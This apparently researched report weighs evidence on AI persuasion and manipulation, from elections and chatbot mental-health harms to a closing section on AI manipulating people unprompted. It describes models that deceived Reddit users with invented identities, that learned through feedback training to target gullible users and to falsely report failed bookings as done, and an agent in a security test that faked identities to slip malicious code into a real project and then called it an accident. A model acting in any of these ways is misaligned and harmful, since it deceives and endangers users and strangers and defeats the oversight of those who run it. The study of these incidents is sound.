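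The petition experiments come closer to manipulation as defined earlier, because the AI had instructions to hide that it was trying to persuade people. Some of its methods also appealed to motives other than judging the evidence, such as the wish to act consistently or avoid regret. They were all somewhat better at getting signatures than facts about the issue, but none had a large enough advantage to suggest that it exploits a special weakness in human psychology.

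### What ethics rules keep researchers from testing

Researchers are not allowed to cause participants real harm, so Akbulut and colleagues invented the supplements and investment funds in their study, and participants could lose at most a small bonus. The study could measure whether an AI changed someone's choice between two fictional sleeping aids, but not whether it could persuade a patient to stop taking heart medicine. The researchers left companionship, romance, mental health and personalised attacks on vulnerable people to future work.

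Exploitation seems most likely to work in these areas. The details that researchers gave the personalised models, such as age and political party, reveal little about a person's weaknesses. A companion app might have data showing that its user's marriage is failing and that he drinks on Sundays. A finding that demographic targeting adds 0.4 percentage points is weak evidence about what that app could do.

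The duty to undo harm also limits what researchers can learn. Before participants left, Costello and colleagues corrected the false beliefs they had created, so they could not find out how long those beliefs would have lasted or whether people would have acted on them. A covert experiment on Reddit got around some of these limits by skipping consent, but this wrongs the people who take part without knowing it.

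The limits are even stricter for the scenarios that matter most to the extinction argument. No ethics board would let an AI try to talk a real laboratory worker into releasing a pathogen. Researchers could study a safer version, in which staff agree in advance to occasional tests and an AI then tries to get one of them to approve a fake change to a safety system. Companies already test employees in a similar way by sending them fake phishing emails.

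## How much AI influence shows up outside experiments

In November 2026, Tadepalli looked for AI influence in elections and on social media and found almost none. Some should be visible by now if AI can out-argue champion debaters in a chat window. The search covered attempts to change people's opinions by writing or talking to them, which is what most experiments measure. It did not cover AI that decides what a platform shows its users, or fraud, where a deceiver can profit from very few victims.

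### The 2026 midterm elections

American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. That was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 election cycle, which implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 per cent of the ads, and Republicans then lost badly. In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, according to Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

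Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that by early September researchers had identified at least 164 ads that used AI, with just under $80 million spent on them. The researchers found the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers, and watching for deepfakes and other AI imagery. These methods would have missed a campaign that used AI only to write the script, so the true total is probably higher.

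These ads differ from the AI in the experiments, though. The AI that beat the debaters could reply to whatever a person had just typed, with a great many facts. A thirty-second television ad can't answer an objection, even if it was made with AI. Using AI to draw a city in flames saves a campaign the cost of a film crew, but there is no particular reason to expect the images to be more convincing than filmed ones. Even if every one of these ads failed, we would learn little about how persuasive a chatbot can be.

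Campaign chatbots are a closer match. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems that campaigns load with approved material and instruct in how to engage voters by text message. They can hold thousands of conversations in a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. One candidate who used them, the West Virginia Democrat Ace Parsi, called himself "personally pretty against AI". A human usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*

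Few voters reply to campaign chatbots. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters responded, and between 10 and 20 per cent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. The response rate was lower in Wisconsin. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million "undecided" voters before a state Supreme Court election, and just over 10,000 answered. Taylor won easily, and would presumably have won without the chatbot.

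The companies that sell these chatbots give higher figures. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political, told NPR that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond. But he also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is about 1 per cent. Both could be true if each voter received several texts, or if many replies just said "stop".

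### Why election results are weak evidence

Tadepalli considers the polls stronger evidence than any of this. If AI messages had changed many minds late in the campaign, the side that sent most of them should have beaten its polls. Republicans did most of the spending on AI ads, but polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

But a polling error can have nothing to do with persuasion. In the national vote for the House of Representatives, polls from the last three weeks had Democrats about 9 points ahead, and the party was on course to win by about 14. The analyst G. Elliott Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, attributes most of the miss to turnout. He says pollsters reached a politically representative sample of the public but guessed wrong about which of those people would vote. If he is right, the error mainly reflects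 pollsters' assumptions, and AI could still have had a modest effect in either direction that the polls don't reveal.

If AI ads gained the Republicans one point, cutting the Democrats' winning margin from 15 points to 14, nobody could have noticed, because nobody saw the election without the ads. Ads that ran all summer would also have moved the polls, so there would be no late swing. And a party that expects to lose has more reason to try a new tactic, which can make the tactic look useless even when it helps a little.

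The Republicans' AI spending would not have explained a landslide win for them either. The midterms make a huge effect very hard to believe, but they don't show whether there was a small effect or none.

### From a million messages to a few hundred voters

If an AI campaign texts a million voters and 1.7 per cent reply, it hears from 17,000 people. If 10 to 20 per cent of them stay for a long conversation, the AI gets a proper chance to argue with roughly 1,700 to 3,400 people.

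The reported figures stop there, so this estimate assumes that the AI wins over one in ten of the people it talks to at length and that each text costs three cents. The campaign would then gain 170 to 340 supporters for $30,000, or $88 to $176 per supporter. The table gives the results for other reply rates.

| Reply rate | Replies | Long conversations | Supporters gained (assuming 1 in 10) | Cost of each (assuming 3 cents a text) |
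|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (Wisconsin) | 9,000 | 900–1,800 | 90–180 | $167–$333 |
| 1.7% (campaign that Tadepalli cites) | 17,000 | 1,700–3,400 | 170–340 | $88–$176 |
| 5% (Santalucia's lower figure) | 50,000 | 5,000–10,000 | 500–1,000 | $30–$60 |
| 10% (Santalucia's upper figure) | 100,000 | 10,000–20,000 | 1,000–2,000 | $15–$30 |

Simon cites an estimate in the middle of this range, $48 to $75 for each voter won over by AI, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. It is based on two survey experiments with 10,417 people and a simulation of real campaign conditions. The table suggests that any such estimate depends heavily on the reply rate, since going from the Wisconsin rate to Santalucia's upper figure cuts the cost to about a tenth.

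Long conversations are also an imperfect sign of success. An hour of texting may contain only a handful of messages, and Santalucia's measure of engagement was ten or more texts. Some people who keep texting will already support the candidate, and others will be making fun of the candidate. Nathan Rifkin, whose company works for progressive campaigns, warned NPR that people can lead chatbots to say "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice. But a voter might change sides after one good answer about tax without being counted as engaged.

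### Fake accounts and foreign governments

If AI persuasion worked well outside experiments, foreign governments' influence operations should be among the first to benefit. These governments have fewer scruples than a congressional campaign and don't have to worry about offending their own voters by using bots.

Researchers often rate these operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020, before he investigated such operations at OpenAI. The scale measures how far an operation's material spreads and has six categories. In the lowest, the material stays within one community on one platform. In the second, it either reaches several communities on one platform or appears on several platforms without spreading on any of them. In the third, it spreads through several communities on several platforms. An operation reaches the fourth category when mainstream news media repeat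 its claims, the fifth when celebrities or politicians amplify them, and the sixth when it provokes a government response or a call to violence.

OpenAI's first report on the subject, in 2024, covered five operations, and none scored above 2. Tadepalli notes that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This evidence of failure is old, given how quickly the technology changes.

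Anthropic described a more serious case in 2025. A commercial operator had used Anthropic's model Claude to run more than 100 invented political personas for paying clients, and to decide when each should comment, like or share. Nothing the personas posted went viral, but they interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. The operator seemed to care more about sustained engagement than about going viral.

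An operation like that would score low on the Breakout Scale even if it worked, because the scale rates how far an operation spreads, not how well it persuades. A persona could slowly win over one gardening group without spreading any further, while a false story that a newspaper prints to mock it might reach many people and convince none of them. AI companies can also report only the operations they catch on their own systems. They see little of what operators do with open models on private computers, and they presumably catch clumsy operators more easily than skilful ones.

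Tadepalli also cites the Midas Project, a watchdog group that found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chip maker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that a slick one-line post from an unknown account has ever changed anybody's mind. That is probably true of a single post, but a swarm of accounts is meant to make an opinion look common, and readers may absorb that impression without remembering any of the posts. Nobody has yet shown that this happens on a scale that matters.

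Single acts of deception are better documented. *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) lists uses of AI around the 2024 American elections, including Russian attempts at interference and a robocall (an automated phone call) in which a fake President Biden urged people not to vote in a primary. After the call went out to New Hampshire voters, American regulators made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal (Wisconsin Public Radio). A response like that puts the call in the top category of Nimmo's scale, even though it may have stopped very few people from voting, which is another reason to be careful with the scale.

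### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the best test of AI persuasion among people who did not know they were in a study, though it should not have taken place. They secretly used AI accounts to post comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Users award a point called a delta to commenters who change their minds, so the forum has a record of who persuades whom.

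According to Linch, the AI's accounts reached the 98th percentile of persuasiveness compared with real users, using GPT-4o, a model that is now old. OpenAI had put the same model much lower, at about the 78th percentile, in a more conventional test where paid raters compared its written arguments with human ones from the same forum.

The AI also lied freely, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Linch finds this readiness to lie more informative than the exact percentile. A system trying to seize power, or working for someone who was, would be unlikely to follow research ethics, so an experiment that ignores them may be more realistic.

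The objections are still serious. The people on the forum had agreed to argue with strangers, but not to be research subjects, and they could not withdraw from a study they knew nothing about. Someone who had survived a rape might have told her own story in reply to an invented one. The researchers could reasonably say that a warning would have changed how people behaved, but the same is true of much research that is forbidden. They abandoned the study after a public backlash.

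A high percentile may represent a modest rate of success, because most comments on the forum change nobody's mind. The users had also asked for counter-arguments, so the AI never had to win their attention or persuade people who wanted to be left alone. Still, the experiment shows that AI's advantage can persist outside the laboratory, among people who are not being paid and who can compare its arguments with human ones.

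### Fraud

Criminals need far fewer successes than politicians do. Suppose a gang sends the same million texts for the same $30,000, and 17,000 people reply. If one in a thousand of those people loses $5,000 (both figures are invented), the gang takes $85,000 from 17 victims, whereas 17 votes would be worthless to almost any campaign.

A low reply rate may even help the gang. People who answer a friendly message from a stranger are probably lonelier or more trusting than those who delete it, so the gang is left with a short list of promising targets, and AI can keep up a long conversation with each of them. A recruiter for an extremist movement could work in much the same way, ignoring everyone who stops replying, because a single attacker is enough to kill people. In both cases, the average effect on recipients could be almost nil even though the harm to a few of them is terrible.

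AI can also help fraudsters deceive someone who is neither lonely nor especially trusting. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but was reassured by a video call with deepfakes of the officer and several colleagues, and sent about $25 million.

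This case bears more directly on the extinction argument than the midterms do. The employee was suspicious and made the usual check, but the fraudsters had faked what the employee checked against. They exploited a habit of trusting familiar faces and an organisation that let one person move a very large sum. An attack on a power station or a laboratory might look similar. But this firm lost money, which a firm can survive. A global catastrophe would require much more than such a fraud, and how much more depends on what the deceived person controls.

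### Explaining the gap

AI's influence is much easier to find in experiments than outside them, for four plausible reasons. People may ignore AI, campaigns may not yet know how to use it, its influence may go undetected, or the experimental results may not carry over to the real world.

Lack of attention explains almost all of the texting figures, since about 99 in 100 voters in Wisconsin never engaged with the chatbot. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that AI is not at its best when it has to "rescue channels that people already hate". The Reddit result fits this explanation, because the AI did well once people were willing to read what it wrote.

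Slow adoption remains a plausible explanation even though spending on AI ads grew fast, because most of that money went into making the old kind of ad. AAPC (2026), a survey of members of the American Association of Political Consultants, asked how AI had been most valuable in their work. Thirty-eight per cent mentioned drafting proposals and other internal documents, and only 16 per cent mentioned generating creative content such as videos and graphics. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns are still learning and have much left to try, though strategists who lost have a motive to say so. Javaid's *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026) adds that the data AI companies gathered during this election will help them aim later ads at very narrow audiences.

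The hardest explanation to rule out is that AI influence is working but hidden. Santalucia said that clients prefer not to talk publicly about their chatbots. Voters would also be unable to see some of the influence. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republican campaigns that used AI to simulate pools of voters and predict which ads would work on them. If a campaign chose a speech this way, a person would still deliver it. Millions of Americans now also choose to ask chatbots about elections. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, found that the chatbots get voting facts wrong and sometimes recommend candidates. Counting ads or texts would miss that influence, and the people affected are already giving the AI their attention.

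The last explanation is that the experiments make AI look more persuasive than it is. Tadepalli calls them "easy-mode persuasion", because participants sign up to listen, trust the AI by default and probably don't hold their views very strongly. Linch makes a similar complaint about the charity experiment, because gifts of a few pence may be weak evidence about larger ones.

In an October 2026 assessment, Linch gave the real-world evidence more weight than the experiments, but warned that we understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking. That weighting is reasonable for Linch's question, because Linch counts getting people's attention and building relationships as parts of persuasion. By that definition, an AI that voters ignore is a poor persuader, however good its arguments are. The experiments may be the better guide to how persuasive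 an AI is once it has someone's attention.

A campaign could get better evidence by randomly assigning the people who reply to its texts to the AI, a human volunteer or a plain list of polling stations. In the example with a million messages, 17,000 people reply, and the effect among them would be 1 or 2 per cent, which a large follow-up survey might just pick up. Texting half the contact list and comparing the two halves would not work, because the AI wins over only 170 to 340 people, or about 0.03 per cent of the list at most, and no survey could detect that. If the AI did well among the people who replied, the problem in 2026 was getting people's attention. If it did no better than the list of polling stations, the laboratory results do not carry over to real campaigns.

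If slow adoption is limiting AI's influence, that influence should grow by the 2028 presidential election even if the models stay the same. Researchers would need help from AI companies to find influence that has gone undetected. A company could have its chatbot decline to recommend candidates to a randomly chosen group of users, then ask both those users and the others how they voted.

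## Emotional dependence, delusion and self-harm among users

Political campaigns struggle to get people to reply to chatbots, but many people start conversations with chatbots themselves, sometimes when they are in acute distress. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) estimates that about 8.2 million young Americans, nearly one in five, ask chatbots for mental health advice. That share was 13.1 per cent a year earlier, and is now about the same as the share who get professional counselling.

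Talking to a chatbot is probably harmless for most users, and some may find it helpful. But a small number have become dependent on a chatbot, lost touch with reality or killed themselves after long conversations with one. These cases involve psychological vulnerability more directly than election campaigns do, though usually nobody set out to exploit it.

### How a chatbot could make someone worse

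Suppose a man who lives alone starts to suspect that his neighbours are watching him. If he told his sister, she would probably say he was imagining it, and if he persisted, she might ring his doctor. But it is three in the morning, so he tells a chatbot. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, partly because of how developers train them. This one treats his suspicion as fact and helps him work out why the neighbours are watching him.

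The next night he does not have to start again, because the chatbot has a record of what he said. His suspicion is now background to every conversation, along with his name and job. He goes back whenever he feels anxious, and each time he feels better for a while. His sister still argues with him and begins to seem cold by comparison, so he rings her less, although she was the person most likely to notice that he was ill. With nobody contradicting him, he becomes surer that he is right and has even more reason to talk to the chatbot.

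Many of these steps appear in real cases. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes how delusions can develop when chatbots encourage grandiose or paranoid ideas. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) collects 18 reported cases of severe harm and mentions chatbots that told people with well-managed schizophrenia that their diagnoses were wrong.

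It is hard to tell from such cases whether the illness or the conversations came first. People who are becoming psychotic often sleep badly and avoid their families anyway, so the man's nightly conversations could be a symptom of his illness, a cause of it, or both.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also used the 18 cases to write 2,160 scenarios about users in decline, and ran them on four AI models. Of the classified replies, 53 per cent improved the user's situation and 37 per cent made it worse. Because the researchers scripted the users' decline in advance, the test measures how often a chatbot responds badly to someone in trouble, not whether it causes the trouble. Another AI model classified each reply separately, without seeing the earlier conversation.

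### The attachment trial

A randomised trial can show cause and effect, at least among people well enough to take part. In the largest one on this subject, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The participants were representative of the population, and a third had already used AI for company or emotional support in the past year.

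The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, controlled the AI's manner with a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal calculations that can be made stronger or weaker. At high settings the model joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user, like a companion, while at low settings it was cool and formal, like a tool. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five settings and to conversations about either personal matters or British politics.

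| Measure, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Lead of companion-like over tool-like models (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first conversation | 11 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth conversation | 4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool | 14.5 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

As the weeks went by, people enjoyed the companion-like models less but became sadder when conversations ended. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose the AI. They also felt less understood over time, whereas human friends usually come to understand each other better as the early excitement wears off. Kirk and colleagues compare the pattern to addiction, in which "wanting" can separate from "liking".

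About 23 per cent of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that giving people a companion-like model instead of a tool-like one would lead one additional person in every 23 to show this pattern, or one in every 11 if the conversations were also personal. They call the pattern a signal of dependency forming, but someone could show it and still be well.

The companion-like models had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. They lifted people's mood after a conversation, but by less as the month went on. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

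At the end, participants could choose to spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Of those who had talked to it daily, 44 per cent did so, compared with about 28 per cent of a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to it only once. This gap is suggestive, but the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, so something other than daily contact may explain it. Some people may also have said goodbye out of politeness, which people often show to machines. On average, the companion-like models did not get significantly more goodbyes than the tool-like ones.

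Kirk and colleagues found that people became most attached to a moderately warm model, because the warmest setting put them off. The typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from the neutral setting to the one that produced the most attachment. They also found that models had been getting warmer since 2023.

### Whether AI makes people lonelier

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran the opposite experiment by blocking 625 American ChatGPT users from more than thirty AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for a single day. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, enough to move a typical person about four places in a group of 100 ranked by loneliness. The difference remained two weeks after people could use AI again.

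The result is surprising because these people mostly used ChatGPT to get things done, not for company. Without it, they saw more people in person, and some asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. Using an AI could therefore weaken people's other relationships a little, even if the AI never pretends to be a friend.

However, participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and may have expected to feel better. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more, but people who used it for more hours a day did not, which is odd if time spent with AI makes people lonely.

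AI can also relieve loneliness in the short term. *Do AI companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a review published by an app maker, describes experiments in which a short session with a companion chatbot helped about as much as talking to a person. It also describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. Both could be true of the same person if a chatbot relieves loneliness for an evening but increases it over a year.

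Confiding in a chatbot may help less than confiding in a friend. According to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* found the lowest well-being among users who opened up most to their AI companions, especially those with few people to talk to. But this may be because unhappy people have more to confide.

Researchers also disagree about what to call these bonds. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when a company changes their companion's personality, which shows that the companion mattered to them. But *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies which concluded that the evidence falls short of showing true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction.

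### How many users show signs of crisis

The experiments above provide evidence about the general population, but little about people who are already ill. The best-known figures on users in crisis come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of serious trouble. Platformer converted the shares into headcounts using a total of 800 million weekly users. By February 2026 the total had passed 900 million, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). For the last column of the table, we assume that the shares had not changed.

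| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users | At 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows cannot be added together. OpenAI also warns that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 people in a million show signs of psychosis. A detector that finds 240 of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the others will flag about 740 people, or 0.07 per cent of users, but two-thirds of those flagged will be healthy.

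These large headcounts do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's 900 million users have it at the same rate, about 3 million of them have schizophrenia regardless of what they do online, nearly five times as many as the 630,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. American government surveys find that more than one adult in a hundred makes a suicide plan in a given year. The weekly share of 0.15 per cent among ChatGPT users is not obviously out of line with that, although weekly and yearly shares cannot be compared directly because the same people may be counted in many different weeks.

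So the figures are about what we might expect if ChatGPT had no effect on its users' mental health. They are also compatible with ChatGPT making many of these people worse, since it could aggravate an illness they already had. To find out whether it does harm, researchers would need to follow similar people who do and do not use chatbots, and count how many in each group become ill or get worse.

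### Deaths and court cases

Individual cases can show in more detail what a chatbot wrote to someone in crisis, but they also rarely establish what caused the outcome. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American, died by suicide in April 2025 after long exchanges with ChatGPT. According to Hashe's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT safeguards fail during extended conversations*, Raine's parents allege in a lawsuit that the chatbot gave him harmful instructions, romanticised suicide and discouraged him from seeking his family's help.

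His death and his extensive use of ChatGPT are established, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can fail in long conversations. The courts will have to decide whether the chatbot contributed to his death. In February 2026 a California court brought together several mental health cases involving ChatGPT. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement, arguing that the first filings often leave out many facts. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several American states have also subpoenaed the company over user safety.

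NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst. She confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her case suggests that a chatbot might do harm without encouraging self-harm, if people confide in it instead of someone who could step in. But we cannot know whether she would have told a person if there had been no chatbot.

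In another case, recounted by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, a man in Britain told an AI companion about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and it replied "we have to find a way". He later pleaded guilty, but it is unclear whether he would have gone ahead without the companion's encouragement.

### Detecting risky behaviour in conversations

Developers can reduce these harms if they notice them in time. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that after a joint study with MIT found troubling results among heavy users, OpenAI's safety researchers considered encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions. Some staff thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the company did not pursue the idea until reports of severe cases emerged months later. OpenAI's newer models seem better. Clinicians who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o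 on difficult conversations found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from GPT-5.

Other safeguards depend on recognising a crisis and alerting someone. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested OpenAI's parental alerts in 2026. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts and received no alerts. OpenAI replied, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, that alerts can take hours to activate after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. The testers answered that they had left some accounts linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced alerts.

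In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft team (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposed monitoring the chatbot's messages instead of the user, because a monitor cannot detect whether someone is being harmed. Harm depends on the person's life and may take weeks to develop. The team chose eight warning signs. In four of them, the AI claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human past. In the others, it asks the user to stay for the AI's sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree whatever happens, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

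Their best detector picks out suspicious replies with a statistical filter that takes little compute, then checks them with a language model. On replies that a person had labelled, about 86 per cent of its flags were correct, and it caught about 76 per cent of what it should have flagged. It flagged 1.5 per cent of replies in a sample of ordinary conversations and 14.9 per cent in conversations linked to delusions.

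The warning signs also came in clusters. If the AI had just asked a user to stay for the AI's sake, it was about seven times as likely as usual to do so again in its next reply. This fits a conversation in which each message encourages more of the same, although the user may be steering it as much as the AI is.

Akpinar and colleagues stress that a flag is not evidence of harm, and nobody has yet shown which patterns of flags predict that a user will get worse. The eight signs might also miss a chatbot that calmly helped the man with the suspicious neighbours to interpret their behaviour, without claiming to love him or promising always to agree.

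### When private harm would become a public danger

Some users suffer serious harm, but the harm is concentrated in a small group. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2 per cent of teenagers who use ChatGPT chat for more than three hours without a break. Even if a chatbot had caused all 630,000 possible cases of psychosis or mania, these people would be scattered around the world and believe different things. One man thinks his neighbours are spies, and a woman elsewhere is waiting for a soulmate. They are in no position to act together to overthrow a government.

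That would change if one system encouraged the same false belief in many people at once, either because someone had instructed it to or because an update was faulty. The danger would also depend on who the users were, since a deluded person working in the control room of a chemical plant could endanger thousands.

Dependence could matter more than delusion because it is probably much more common. If 100 million people switched from a tool-like assistant to a companion-like one, and the trial's estimate of one in 23 held outside the trial, over 4 million additional people would want the AI more while liking it less. Most of them would carry on with their lives, but they might be reluctant to give the system up, and whoever controlled it could ask them for money, votes or help. The trial measured whether people wanted to keep talking to the AI, but it didn't test whether they would do what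 it asked.

A weak effect on nearly everyone could also change a society more than a severe effect on a few. In the trial, participants talked to a model for only two or three hours in total over a month. Talking to a companion-like model increased their belief that AI is really conscious by about 5 points out of 100, compared with talking to a tool-like one. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious, but if enough voters came to believe it was, a government might find it harder to switch off a dangerous system.

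## Whether AI systems manipulate people without being told to

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI to change people's minds. The argument that AI could take control by manipulating people depends on AI doing so without being told to, because nobody would instruct a system to deceive the staff who can switch it off. An AI might do this because its training had rewarded manipulation, or because deceiving someone would help it finish a job. The effect of training is easier to study, since researchers can train an AI themselves.

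### How approval teaches flattery

Developers train many chatbots to give answers that people rate highly. Suppose a woman asks whether she should open a third café. One answer praises her courage, and another points out that her second café is losing money. If enough people in her position prefer the praise, training makes the model more likely to praise. Researchers call this habit of telling people what they want to hear "sycophancy".

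Early studies found that chatbots tended to confirm what users already believed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) noted that it was unclear how much of this came from people's ratings and how much from the text the models had first learned from. To see how far approval alone could change a model's behavior, they repeatedly retrained a small model with safety training on thumbs up or down ratings from other AI models playing its users.

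Within a few rounds, the model was doing much worse things than flattering people. It encouraged simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In another task, it had to book tickets with a tool that kept failing. The users disliked hearing about errors and could not see what the tool had done, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. In a later version of the therapy task, the researchers made 98 per cent of the users independent-minded and the other 2 per cent gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to use details in the users' backgrounds to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged harmful behaviour in the smaller group and gave the others sensible advice.

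A rough calculation with invented figures shows why training would favour this. Suppose independent users approve of honest advice 80 per cent of the time and of encouragement 40 per cent of the time, while gullible users approve of honest advice 40 per cent of the time and of encouragement 90 per cent of the time.

| What the chatbot does | Approvals from 980 independent users | Approvals from 20 gullible users | Total |
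|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 784 | 8 | 792 |
| Encourages everyone | 392 | 18 | 410 |
| Encourages only the gullible | 784 | 18 | 802 |

Honesty scores almost as well as targeting, but training keeps pushing towards whatever scores a little better.

Standard tests for sycophancy and offensive language showed no difference between the targeting model and the original, presumably because the model misbehaved only when a user seemed gullible. Adding safety examples to the training data, even when they made up three-quarters of it, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's test scores. Using another AI to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about tickets and began talking users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

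No real people took part in this experiment, and the models are now old. Williams and colleagues argue that their result matters as long as a few real users reward harmful replies, which is plausible. But when they trained models over longer conversations, training became unstable and produced no more manipulation than before. We can therefore learn little from their experiment about an AI that manipulates someone patiently over months.

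Williams and colleagues cite a study from about the same time that partly supports the finding. In it, training on real people's ratings taught models to convince the raters that wrong answers were right. However, paid raters are harder to target individually because the model usually knows nothing about them. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen raised a similar concern about training models on people's short-term preferences.

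Training does not always make models worse, though. Anthropic (2026) investigated the origin of a related fault, biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies what it is doing. The company found examples in its training records, but they did not become more common as training went on, and adding more exercises in good behaviour reduced the fault. Williams and colleagues had seen similar reasoning in their own models, whose private reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In both cases, the model's explanation of its motives is poor evidence of its actual motives.

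### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Training that rewards approval can explain why a chatbot would manipulate the person it is talking to. In July 2026, an AI agent also tried to deceive strangers who had never asked it for anything.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well agents could attack a simulated computer network. Its *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

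In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of the exercise, according to a summary of AISI's technical report reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison (2026). It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used one to vouch for code that another had submitted. It also wrote to the maintainers under false names. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reported that after someone spotted the malware, the agent called it an accident and arranged more endorsements, timed to look independent. These fake endorsements were a very small version of the synthetic consensus that Schroeder and colleagues fear swarms could produce.

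The deception failed. A maintainer refused to approve the code, and another user warned publicly that it contained malware. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being vigilant.

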